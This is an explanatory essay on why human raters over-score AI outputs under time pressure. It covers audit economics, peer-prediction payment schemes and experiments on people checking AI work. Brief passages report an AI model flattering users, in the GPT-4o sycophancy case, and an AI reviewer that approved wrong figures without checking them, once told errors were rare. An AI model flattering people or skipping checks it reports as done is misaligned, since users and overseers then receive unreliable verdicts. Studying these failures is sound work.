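# Over-scoring of AI outputs by human reviewers under time pressure, and what blinding, audits and rotation do about it

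## How people grade AI outputs and what counts as over-scoring

Companies that build AI models pay people to judge the models' outputs, such as summaries, code and answers to medical questions. A rater is anyone who scores an output or decides whether it is acceptable. Developers use these grades to train models, rank them and help decide whether to release them, so one rater's generous grading can affect all three.

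Over-scoring means giving an output a higher score than the rater's own full check would support, either knowingly or by skipping the check. Raters may do this when approving is quicker than objecting. The usual remedies are hiding information from the rater (blinding), re-checking a sample of finished work (audits) and regularly changing who rates what (rotation). No experiment appears to have varied how much a rater gains from quick approval and then measured the scores given to AI outputs. The indirect evidence comes from experiments on people checking AI work, workers' own accounts, approval jobs in other professions and statistical analysis of ratings.

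### From a model's answer to an accepted grade

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reprints the rubric, a written guide to what each score means, for a set of summaries that OpenAI collected. Raters score coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality separately, from 1 to 7. To earn a 7 on accuracy, a summary must contain no incorrect statements or misleading implications. Adding anything absent from the source, "no matter how small", limits the score to 5, and a substantial invention lowers it to 4. Suppose a news article says a factory will close before the summer, and a language model's summary says it will close in the spring. On a strict reading, the spring closure is an addition, so the summary can earn at most a 5 on accuracy.

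Other projects use different grading tasks. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI's contractors first summarise what a ChatGPT user wanted, then rate and critique several replies. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), raters compared two responses on a six-step preference scale and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. For *Cheems* (2025), a project on training and testing Chinese-language models, 29 full-time annotators scored responses from 0 to 5 and then ranked them. Each annotator completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or about 12 minutes per comparison, including fact-checking.

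Raters often work for neither the developer nor the people who will use the grade. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that many come from crowdsourcing marketplaces or from annotation companies that hire subject experts for temporary projects. The developer, or client, pays the annotation company, or vendor, which pays the rater. Mercor, one such vendor, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Outlier, a platform owned by the vendor Scale AI, pays remote workers by the hour for tasks that include grading the factual accuracy of outputs. Nieman Lab listed OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among the customers.

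The grade then goes to a reviewer, a rater who approves work or returns it. According to HumanSignal's *How to Review Tasks in Label Studio*, a guide to an annotation tool, the reviewer can accept the work, fix and accept it, or reject it, and rejected work can go back to the original annotator. Under the guide, reviewers should evaluate each task as if they were doing it from scratch, down to every statement of fact. If a project has only one layer of review, approved work goes straight into production.

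Larger projects add layers of review, and the client usually does the final check. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), a project to train models that are both helpful and harmless, an annotation firm tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who reached at least 90% accuracy against the researchers' answer keys. The firm's quality team reviewed each finished batch before passing it to the researchers, who sampled at least 10% of it and accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample. Two researchers had to approve any rejection. *SafeMed-R1* (2026), on a medical model, required 95% of the items in an audit sample to qualify and sent the batch back for rework if the sample fell short. In the *Cheems* project one team verified 30% of the annotations, another team verified a further 30%, and researchers validated the result.

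These checks can discard many annotations. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier Nvidia dataset, every annotation had at least two human reviews, and the vendor and the researchers together excluded about half of all annotations.

Software now does part of the checking. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) describes AI agents that compare each annotation with the project's quality rules, while human experts handle the edge cases. Some human reviewers therefore now start with an automated assessment instead of a blank form, and their job is to confirm or overturn it.

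The client then uses the grades, most often for training. Developers commonly use human judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much people would favour an answer. They then adjust the main model to earn higher predictions. If raters regularly give a 7 to summaries like the one about the factory, the reward model will attach little or no penalty to small made-up details. Lenient grades can also distort benchmarks. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes a system for testing AI applications that uses human labels as its trusted reference set and counts only the AI judges that agree with those labels closely enough towards the automated score. If the labels were lenient, the system would select lenient judges, which would then grade far more outputs than any person could.

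A release decision draws on looser evidence. Before OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, internal experts tried the new version by hand and a small group of users tried it live. Some experts reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated evaluations looked good and the users seemed to like the model, so the company launched it. OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered and agreed with people too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) calls the launch "the wrong call". The case did not involve contractors rushing through a queue, but it is relevant because favourable ratings carried more weight than the objections of people who had looked closely.

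At each handover, someone is waiting for approval. The rater waits for the reviewer, and a rejection can mean redoing the task or losing the job and the pay. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), a study of outsourced data work, reproduces instructions warning that workers who give low-quality responses "will be banned and not paid". The vendor waits for the client to accept the batch, since a failed batch means rework, and the client's engineers wait for data they can use. An approval lets them all move on, whereas a justified objection mainly benefits people later in the process, who may never learn that anyone objected.

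### Four routes to the same high score

Suppose the factory summary comes back with a 7 for accuracy. The record looks the same however the rater arrived at it.

Perhaps the rater noticed the spring closure, knew that it capped the score at 5, and entered a 7 anyway to avoid an argument or a rejected task. In that case more training would not help, because the rater already knows the right answer. Changing the reward for approval might help, as might raising the chance that somebody notices the inflated score. *Cheems* tried to make detection more likely by mixing samples with known answers into the review tasks and allowing later stages to reject work that earlier reviewers had approved, so that simply agreeing carried a risk.

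A rater may also score an article without opening it, and some tools make this easy to do and hard to detect. *OASIS* (2026) describes a platform on which a language model grades learners' work and people review its scores. Reviewers can accept scores in bulk where confidence is high, but to override one they must write a comment explaining the disagreement. The system marks an item as "accepted" whether the reviewer studied it or cleared it along with fifty others. The remedy for unread work is to make it harder to record a verdict without forming one, and to give reviewers enough time to read. *Project Kaleidoscope* requires reviewers to pick a label from the rubric instead of approving or rejecting the AI judge's label. This is meant to reduce automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion. It is probably only a partial cure, since the screen still displays the suggested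 label and a hurried reviewer can copy it.

A conscientious rater can also read both texts and miss the discrepancy. Threats and bonuses do little to help someone who has already made the effort, but expertise, better tools or a second reader might. Wang and colleagues required people who rated science questions to have relevant degrees and people who rated code to have work experience, and encouraged all of them to check facts by searching the internet.

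Finally, the rater may have noticed the wording and considered it fair, because a factory that closes "before the summer" would ordinarily be understood to close in the spring. In that case people disagree in good faith about the standard, and someone needs to rule on it. HumanSignal gives the example of a prompt that asks for "a handful of ideas". Until the team lead decides how many that is, workers will disagree about the number and reviewers will grade similar tasks inconsistently.

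Graders can score the same output very differently. In the validation work for *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators trained to grade business-school cases scored the same model response using different rubrics, and their scores ranged from 0% to 100%. A shared rubric reduces such differences but doesn't eliminate them. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), annotators who hadn't taken part in the conversations behind a rubric sometimes interpreted it differently than its designer intended. On commercial projects, the client sets the standard. *The Data-Production Dispositif* defines "accurate" in this setting as whatever the client believes to be true. A rater can therefore depart from the client's standard without overlooking anything.

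Of these four raters, only the one who passed a known defect and the one who skipped the article over-scored. The rater who read carefully and missed the discrepancy gave the score that a full check supported, but the check was not good enough. If the strict reading of the rubric is right, all four made a false approval, meaning they accepted a defective output. Rejecting a sound output is a false rejection.

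Unlike the other terms, leniency describes a pattern over many scores. A lenient rater consistently scores higher than the outputs warrant, or higher than other raters do, and a severe rater consistently scores lower. Any of the four routes will make a rater look lenient if repeated often enough.

The scores alone seldom show which route a rater took, and measures of agreement between raters can show that scores differ but not why. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the variation in human ratings to "differences in interpretation, attention, and even motivation", which covers all four possibilities. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings per item, kept the three closest to each other, and dropped the item if even those lay more than two points apart. They thought so wide a gap suggested either a very subjective task or raters who had missed something important, and dropping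 the item meant they did not have to decide which. They also found that raters from one vendor gave strong preferences more often than raters from another, and suggested that the vendors might train people differently or that one vendor's prompts might have been easier.

### One hundred outputs

The same difficulty appears in the summary figures for a whole batch. For example, a reviewer judges 100 outputs, of which experts have separately determined that 20 are defective and 80 are sound. The experts' verdicts are called reference labels, and they serve as the correct answers when someone tests a rater.

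| | Approved | Returned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The reviewer reports a pass rate of 88%, but only 80% of the outputs are sound. The reviewer decided correctly on 84 of the 100 outputs, returning 8 defective ones and approving 76 sound ones, for an accuracy of 84%. Neither figure shows that the reviewer approved 12 of the 20 defective outputs, a false-approval rate of 60%, while rejecting only 4 of the 80 sound ones, a false-rejection rate of 5%. Nearly 14% of the approved work the client receives is defective.

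The pass rate does not show this because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. Twelve false approvals raise it and four false rejections lower it, so it ends up only eight points too high. If the reviewer had returned 12 sound outputs instead of four, the pass rate would have been exactly 80%, with the false-approval rate still at 60%. The client also does not know the true share of sound outputs, and good work would produce a high pass rate too. Scale AI reports that the laboratories it supplies accept 97% of its data on the first pass, which could mean that the data has very few defects or that the laboratories check it lightly.

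This reviewer's errors also shrink the measured differences between models. If a share *s* of a model's outputs is sound, the reviewer will report a pass rate of 0.95*s* + 0.60(1 − *s*), or 0.60 + 0.35*s*. A model with 80% sound outputs scores 88%, and one with 90% scores 91.5%. The real gap of ten points shrinks to 3.5, small enough to be mistaken for noise in a modest sample.

Accuracy also misleads because most of the outputs are sound, so approval is usually correct. Someone who approved all 100 without reading any would be right 80 times, only four fewer than the reviewer. When defects are rarer, approving everything can score higher than reviewing. If the same reviewer checks 2,000 outputs, of which 100 are defective, accuracy rises to about 92%, although the reviewer still misses 60 of the defects. Approving everything unread would score 95%.

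Acceptance rules based on overall agreement share this weakness. A reviewer with 92% agreement passes a 90% threshold. Under the minimum sample in *Safe RLHF*, the client would check 10 of the 100 decisions. If it draws them at random, judges each one correctly and accepts the batch when at least nine agree, even the original batch, at 84%, will pass about half the time.

The false-approval rate shows that there is a problem, but calculating it requires knowing which outputs were defective, which the reviewer's own decisions can't establish. The rate also doesn't identify the cause. Two reviewers could produce exactly the table above for different reasons. One might read all 100 outputs and recognise only 8 of the 20 defects. The other might read half the batch with some care, catching 8 of its 10 defects and wrongly returning 4 of its 40 sound outputs, then approve the other half unread.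 Training could help the first reviewer, but the second needs a reason, or the time, to read the rest.

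## Why approving can pay better than checking

A reviewer who approves half a batch unread may be responding sensibly to the terms of the job. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats this as moral hazard, because a company can't directly observe how carefully an annotator works, and the annotator can turn in poor ratings without bearing the full consequences. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models an annotator who weighs the value of the pay against the effort of earning it. Applying the same reasoning to a single approval gives an estimate of how often someone must audit approvals to make checking worth the reviewer's time.

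### What a check costs and what it earns

Suppose a rater has the factory summary on screen and can either approve it unread or open the article first. The values below are illustrative, not measured.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | Value of a minute to the rater | $0.50 |
| *c* | Minutes needed to check the output | 10 |
| *r* | Extra minutes a rejection costs (justification, dispute, rework) | 6 |
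| *p* | Chance that the output is defective | 0.20 or 0.05 |
| *d* | Chance that a check finds the defect | 0.8 |
| *a* | Chance that someone audits an approval | to be worked out |
| *F* | Rater's loss if an audit finds a false approval | $100 |

A rater who approves an output without reading it loses nothing at the time. The rater loses *F* only if the output is defective and an auditor picks it, so the expected loss is *p·a·F*.

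Checking costs *w·c* every time. With probability *p·d* the rater finds a defect and spends a further *w·r* on rejecting the output. With probability *p*(1 − *d*) the rater misses the defect, approves anyway, and still risks the penalty. The expected cost is therefore *w·c* + *p·d·w·r* + *p*(1 − *d*)*·a·F*. Checking is the cheaper choice when

*p·d·*(*a·F* − *w·r*) > *w·c*

The bracket holds what the rater gains from catching a defect, which is the expected penalty avoided minus the trouble of rejecting. The rater gains this on only a fraction *p·d* of outputs but pays for a check on all of them. Solving for the audit rate gives

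*a* > (*w*/*F*)*·*(*r* + *c*/(*p·d*))

When 20% of outputs are defective, a $5 check finds a defect 16 times in 100, so each defect found costs the rater $31.25 in checking and another $3 in rejecting. Checking pays only if the expected penalty for approving a defect exceeds the total of $34.25. If the rater loses $100 for each approved defect an audit catches, that means auditing about 34% of approvals. When 5% of outputs are defective, each defect found costs $128, which is more than the $100 loss, so the rater would do better to approve unread even if someone audited every approval.

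| Share of outputs that are defective | Audit rate needed if *F* is $100 | *F* needed if the audit rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | $343 |
| 10% | 66% | $655 |
| 5% | 128% (impossible) | $1,280 |
| 1% | 628% (impossible) | $6,280 |

With these values, random audits stop working once fewer than about 6.4% of outputs are defective. The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every defect. If they miss a third of defects, the required rates rise by half.

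A rater who has already noticed the spring closure has spent the ten minutes either way, and now chooses only between $3 of trouble for reporting it and an expected loss of *a·F* for approving the answer. Reporting the defect pays once *a* exceeds *w·r*/*F*, here 3%, however rare defects are. *Safe RLHF* reports a minimum audit sample of 10% from each batch. That rate would be enough to stop this rater from knowingly entering a 7, but would give no one a reason to open the article. A company could see raters report every defect they notice and wrongly conclude that the raters were looking for defects.

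### Better models make skipped checks harder to deter

The term *c*/(*p·d*) grows as *p* shrinks, so each improvement in the model being rated weakens the case for checking its outputs. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a general version of this for people who review an AI system's suggestions. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct results, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More elaborate pay rules can slow this growth, but as long as pay depends only on which results are correct, the expected payment still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero. The proof covers simple bonuses, random spot checks and payment for agreeing with other raters.

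Approving can pay better than checking because, as in the batch of 100, an unread approval is usually correct. Suppose the client verifies every verdict and pays a bonus for each correct one. At a 1% defect rate, the bonus has to reach $628 before a $5 check is worthwhile, and the client would owe it on almost every output, whether or not the reviewer checked. Yin and colleagues propose planting tasks on which the AI is deliberately wrong, so that the client, rather than the model, determines how often checking pays off.

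Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, lists what a rational manager might do instead: delay adopting the better system, accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable one because it keeps people engaged. The less reliable system can let fewer defects through. If 20% of a model's outputs are defective and raters catch four defects in five, the defects they miss make up 4% of its outputs. If 5% of a model's outputs are defective and raters stop checking, all 5% get through. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reaches a similar conclusion from a formal model, in which a high-performing algorithm can produce a worse combined result than a weaker one because people pay less attention.

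The chance of finding a defect, *d*, may also fall below 0.8. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have very serious consequences, cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. If *d* fell to 0.5 at a 5% defect rate, the required audit rate would rise from 128% to 203%.

Making checks quicker lowers the audit rate needed to make checking worthwhile for the reviewer. If highlighted source passages cut the check from ten minutes to two, an audit rate of 28% would be enough at a 5% defect rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a reviewer who skims a code change as weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. It cites an experiment in which people engaged more with an AI's output when verifying it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient.

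### Pride, reputation and deadlines

The model's rater cares only about time and penalties, but many real raters would also dislike approving something they hadn't read. If avoiding that discomfort is worth $5 to them, it offsets the full cost of the check, and the 3% audit rate that deters silence is enough. Pride in catching errors may motivate raters less as the AI improves, because they feel it only when they find something, so its expected value shrinks with *p* just as the expected penalty does. A sense of duty to read everything doesn't depend on finding errors. Bastani and Cachon's work, as Wharton summarises it, implies that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. That conclusion comes from a model of incentives, which doesn't measure how strong such norms are.

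Damage to a rater's reputation can make *F* much larger than a fine would. If a rater would lose $1,000 of future earnings, an audit rate of only 13% is enough to make checking worthwhile at a 5% defect rate. But a client that dismissed people for one false approval would also lose careful raters, who in this example still miss one defect in five. Many clients can't impose large losses. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Spot Check Equivalence* that harsh punishment can motivate effort even with few spot checks, but that in most real applications pay cannot go below zero. If the worst a platform can do is withhold the $5 that ten minutes of work would earn, no audit rate will make a ten-minute check worthwhile for the rater.

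Bigger penalties can also lead auditors to audit less often. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) draws on inspection games, a branch of game theory in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to pay for an inspection. If auditors choose their own rate, they settle on the one at which the rater does equally well by checking or skipping. Doubling *F* halves that rate, from 34% to 17% in the first example, and leaves the amount of skipping unchanged. In laboratory experiments, higher penalties did reduce inspection, although potential offenders responded to them more than the theory predicts. A client can avoid the problem by committing to a fixed audit rate in advance.

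Rejecting an output also carries risks for the reviewer. Suppose a check wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs, as the reviewer in the batch of 100 did, and each wrongful rejection costs the reviewer $20 in addition to the usual six minutes. At a 20% defect rate, the audit rate needed rises from 34% to 40%. The effect is larger when the reviewer is unsure. A reviewer who is 60% sure that "spring" misstates "before the summer" would need an audit rate of about 18% before returning the summary, compared with 3% for someone who is certain and faces no such penalty. People whose work is reviewed have reason to dispute a rejection, because some employers screen on past approvals. For example, Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat* (2014), admitted only workers with more than 95% of their previous tasks approved to an online experiment.

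A deadline raises *w*, since every minute spent on one output leaves less time for the others, and the required audit rate rises in proportion. If time pressure doubles the value of a minute, the audit rate required when 20% of outputs are defective rises from 34% to about 69%. If it triples the value, no random audit is enough. Audit rates of 6% and 9%, respectively, are still enough to encourage reviewers to report defects they already know about, so time pressure should reduce checking more than honest reporting.

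Some deadlines are impossible to meet. Doing 100 checks of ten minutes each takes nearly 17 hours, and a reviewer with an eight-hour day can complete at most 48 of them, whatever the penalty. *Flow-by-Flow* illustrates this capacity problem with an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

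### When reviewers earn more by agreeing

Audits need someone who knows the right answer, which can be expensive. A company might instead give two reviewers the same output and pay each a bonus if their verdicts match. But a reviewer whose colleague approves everything can collect every bonus by doing the same. Checking would take ten minutes, and rejecting a defective output would forfeit the bonus. Neither reviewer gains by changing course alone, so both approving everything is a stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium.

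Careful checking is also stable if the bonus for agreement is large enough, but it pays less. Two reviewers who check every output and are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of them (81% when both are right and 1% when both are wrong). Two who approve everything agree 100% of the time and spend no time checking. They don't need to conspire, because when most outputs are sound, each can guess that the other will approve.

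Peer prediction is a family of payment schemes that try to reward informative answers without an answer key. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) describes a scheme that gives reviewers a point for each agreement, then subtracts the agreement they would reach by chance, given how often each approves other outputs. Two reviewers who approve everything always agree, but their chance agreement is also 1, so each earns 1 − 1 = 0. A reviewer who approves at random also earns zero on average, even if they approve the right share of outputs.

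If the careful pair reviews a batch in which 20% of outputs are defective, each reviewer approves 74% of the batch, because they return a few sound outputs and pass a few defective ones. They would agree about 62% of the time by chance (0.74² + 0.26²), but they actually agree 82% of the time, so each earns about 0.20 points per output. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that full effort with honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. Universal approval remains stable, but it now earns nothing. If there is any nonzero chance that a trusted and reasonably accurate rater also judges each output, honest effort becomes essentially the only equilibrium.

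Rare defects weaken this remedy too. The reward for honest checking is proportional to (2*q* − 1)² times the share of sound outputs times the share of defective ones, where *q* is a careful reviewer's accuracy. At a 5% defect rate, it falls to about 0.06 points, so the company would have to pay about $82 a point to cover $5 of checking work, compared with $24 a point at a 20% defect rate. Since single rewards can be negative, a company that can't charge its reviewers also has to add a constant to every payment. With the constant that Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest, it would pay each reviewer about $87 per output for $5 of work.

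*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) later extended the approach beyond two verdicts, so it can be used with rubrics that have several grades. Another later scheme, the Peer Truth Serum, pays more for agreeing on an uncommon answer, so two reviewers who both return an output earn more than two who both approve it.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, identified a weakness that no such formula can fully remove. Reviewers can coordinate on something easy to see, such as an answer's length or formatting. Suppose half the answers are long, and both reviewers approve the long ones and return the rest. They always agree, while chance predicts agreement only half the time, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula awards 0.5 points per output, more than twice what careful checking earned. The formula cannot distinguish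 agreement about quality from agreement about length. A simpler scheme avoids the problem by comparing a random sample of verdicts with a trusted rater's and paying a flat amount for the rest. For all the schemes they examined, Gao and colleagues proved that adding peer prediction to such spot checks never reduced the number of trusted verdicts needed, because the payment then had to give reviewers a reason to depart from whatever the group was doing.

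Xu and colleagues dispute how far that result extends. They let effort vary by degrees and asked what share of tasks a client would have to spot-check to motivate people as well as a given peer-prediction scheme does. In one simulation with 50 agents, even simply paying for agreement motivated agents better than spot-checking 60% of tasks. But the simulated agents always reported what they saw, the calculation started with everyone already working, and the tasks had four possible answers of fairly similar frequency. The result therefore shows how to keep a diligent group diligent, and is less relevant to reviewers who could all approve a batch that is 95% sound.

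Experiments with people give mixed support to peer prediction. In the *Trick or Treat* study, players privately received one of two candies and reported which it was, with payments that depended on the other players' reports. One payment rule in the paper gives everyone 1.20 or 1.50 if they all name the same candy and an average of 0.91 if they all tell the truth. When uniform answers paid more, most players settled on them. When the researchers changed the payments to discourage uniform answers, players stopped giving them but still didn't become truthful. Most players were consistently truthful when their pay did not depend on other people's reports. However, honesty took no effort in this game because players already knew their candy, so they were more like a rater who has already seen the defect than one who has yet to open the article.

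### Reviewers who trust the drafter too much

A rater can also check too little without any conflict of interest. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who counts all the time later lost to a missed defect as if it were their own, but who can still misjudge how often the AI errs. In the online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people put in less effort when the AI's predictions were confident, which gives some reason to expect such misjudgements to matter.

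In Lijo's model, a defect takes κ minutes to find on average, and the chance of missing it falls exponentially with search time. A missed defect takes *H* minutes to clean up later, and a found one takes *R* minutes to repair. Checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above κ/(*H* − *R*). If the search averages five minutes, a repair takes ten minutes and a cleanup takes ten hours, that threshold is about 0.85%.

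When the model's error rate is above the threshold, 0.85% here, a worker who knows the true rate searches just long enough to bring the rate of missed defects down to that threshold. A better model therefore saves this worker time but doesn't reduce defects in the finished work until its error rate falls below the threshold, where the worker stops checking.

Suppose the worker believes that the AI errs *m* times less often than it does. As long as the worker still does some checking, *m* times as many defects get through, and the total loss, including the later clean-up, is κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes per task. For *m* = 10, the worker appears to save about 12 minutes but loses 33.5 overall. A worker who believes that the AI errs ten times more often than it does loses only about seven minutes. The exact figures depend on the exponential search, but Lijo proved that, for any pattern of detection,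 too much trust never makes the work slower or lets fewer defects through.

Lijo then tested the prediction with language models as the reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked briefs containing nine financial figures for three companies, with one wrong figure seeded in 30% of the briefs. It could look up lines in the companies' accounts, and its prompt set the loss at 3 minutes for each lookup and 10 hours for each missed error. When the prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, all 40 reviews included at least one lookup and the model approved no wrong figures. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, 29 of the 40 reviews included no lookups, and the model approved a wrong figure in 22.5% of all briefs, a false-approval rate of 75% among the defective ones.

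In all three versions of the experiment, the model corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so every miss came from not looking. Skipping the check also made sense given what the model had been told, because a 3% chance of losing 600 minutes is an expected loss of 18 minutes, and a full check took 27. A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo collected no data on people, whose instructions seldom state how long a check takes or how much time an error would lose.

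## Experiments on people checking AI work

No experiment directly tests over-scoring, but the closest ones vary one factor at a time. Some give people less time or make objecting more work. Others add no pressure, but plant errors and count how many of the errors people catch. Most ask for a yes-or-no verdict or an estimate instead of a quality score.

### Shorter time limits

The closest thing to a test of time pressure comes from pathology. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images without AI, and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

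In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong estimate after seeing an inaccurate one from it. Time limits didn't make these reversals more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the correct percentage. The experts also relied on the AI more when time was short. One measure of reliance that Rosbach and colleagues describe is the distance an expert moves from the first estimate, divided by the sum of that distance and the remaining gap between the final estimate and the AI's. An expert who first answers 40%, sees the AI answer 60% and settles on 50% has a reliance of 0.5. Settling on 57% would give 0.85.

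On a continuous scale, hurried people can lean further towards a wrong suggestion without more of them adopting it outright. Something similar could happen with a seven-point rubric, where time pressure might turn a 5 into a 6 without producing an obvious false approval. The finding about frequency is also tentative. Twenty-eight experts making ten timed estimates each with the AI produce 280 estimates, and 7% of those is about 20 reversals, too few to rule out a modest increase. Still, the AI made the experts more accurate on average and offset some of the harm that time limits had done to their unaided estimates.

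Experiments on other kinds of judging suggest that short time limits can be harmless. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers judge documents' relevance to a search topic, with and without time limits. Limits improved the workers' agreement with editors' judgements, and the best results came with 25 to 30 seconds per document. *Crowdsourcing Relevance* (Maddalena, 2017) reports that this benefit emerged from a series of four experiments and was unexpected. A University of Waterloo thesis, *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, compared limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Shorter limits made people faster without significantly reducing the quality of their judgements, and people did at least as well with a paragraph-long excerpt as with the whole document.

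Time limits had a similar effect on image classification in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024). Very short viewing times hurt crowdworkers' performance, but less so as the time increased. Combining several workers' answers preserved data quality and identified the images that needed more viewing time. The workers preferred shorter limits.

In these tasks, unlike in much AI grading, most of the evidence is visible at a glance. A person can often tell from a paragraph whether a document concerns the right topic, but nobody can tell from the factory summary alone that the article says "before the summer" and not "in the spring". Agreement with an editor also counts both kinds of error alike, so it could stay level while false approvals rose and false rejections fell. A time limit on each item also works differently from a quota, which lets reviewers use time saved on one output for the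 next.

Some projects that grade harder material do set a time limit, but it is the same for everyone. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which covers legal practice questions, instructs raters to spend no more than 20 minutes on an evaluation, even if they feel that a precise answer needs longer. Some evaluations involve documents of more than 100 pages, which raters may skim or search. Without a comparison group that had more time, we can't tell how the limit affects the ratings. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) did compare people with sufficient and insufficient time, but the researchers graded essays that the participants wrote, not scores that they gave.

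In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), annotators took about two and a half minutes on average to evaluate an item. In 8% of cases, two annotators' scores differed by more than two points, and the researchers often traced the gap to someone who had given several responses the same score after a very brief evaluation. Other large gaps came from annotators who had taken more than 1,000 seconds, perhaps because their attention had wandered. The annotators chose their own pace, so these timing records can't show that hurrying caused the poor scores.

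### Making objections more work

The argument about incentives depends more on the difference in effort between approving and objecting than on a rater's pace. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, varied that difference directly. They recruited 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. On each screen, participants saw a table and a figure for a particular year and category of emissions, and were asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, copying the kinds of mistake that a language model had made on similar tables.

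Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. In the checking inequality, this raised the effort of rejecting a figure but not the effort of checking it. As the researchers had predicted, people who had to supply a correction objected less often. They approved more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but the two groups did not differ in accuracy once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and time spent.

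Accuracy could stay level because of the mix of items. The analysis covered the last seven of ten tables, four with wrong figures and three with correct ones. A one-point rise in the false-approval rate therefore lowers accuracy by 4/7 of a point, and a one-point fall in the false-rejection rate raises it by 3/7. To keep accuracy level, the false-rejection rate had to fall by a third more than the false-approval rate rose. In a batch where 80% of outputs are sound, the same change in behaviour would raise accuracy considerably, even though reviewers would be approving a larger share of the defective outputs.

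Some of the apparent gain may also have been luck. On a table from BlackBerry, the AI's figure was right, but recognising this required knowing two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. A participant who doubted the figure, couldn't work out a replacement and approved it to move on would still have been marked correct.

The effect on objections was small, but participants only had to type one number, which was often in the table in front of them. A commercial rater may have to write a justification and then defend it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct those flagged as wrong, so that rejecting a figure takes no more effort than accepting it.

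The researchers also offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, for finishing among the most accurate 10%. The offer had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on either kind of error. This is weak evidence against paying for accuracy, because the bonus averaged only 7.5 pence per eligible participant for about nine minutes of checking, and participants couldn't tell whether they were close to winning it. The researchers note that the task may also have been too hard for extra effort to help.

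Rewards had more effect in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), five experiments in which people answered questions with or without advice from an AI that was usually wrong. People with access to the advice almost never answered "I don't know". When accuracy earned a reward, participants asked for advice less often, admitted ignorance somewhat more often and gave more correct answers. They still admitted ignorance far less often than people without the AI. Rewards can evidently change how much people rely on an AI, at least when they are answering questions themselves rather than grading someone else's answer.

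In the emissions experiment, participants' attitudes to AI mattered more than the bonus. Some participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation a week before the task. Those with more favourable attitudes approved more wrong figures and were less accurate. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, and fewer than half of the final participants had taken the survey, so something else about these people may explain the difference. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those with favourable attitudes, which suggests that an ordinary pool of crowdworkers may contain fewer sceptics than a client would want.

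Whether slower reviewers did better depends on the analysis. The total time a participant spent had almost no correlation with accuracy, and people spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it rightly or wrongly. But when Beck and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by time and controlled for other characteristics, the slower groups were more accurate. They approved fewer wrong figures but rejected more correct ones. The simple correlation could have missed this pattern because a few people left a screen open while doing something else. Careful people may also be both slower and better at the task, in which case forcing a careless person to slow down might achieve little.

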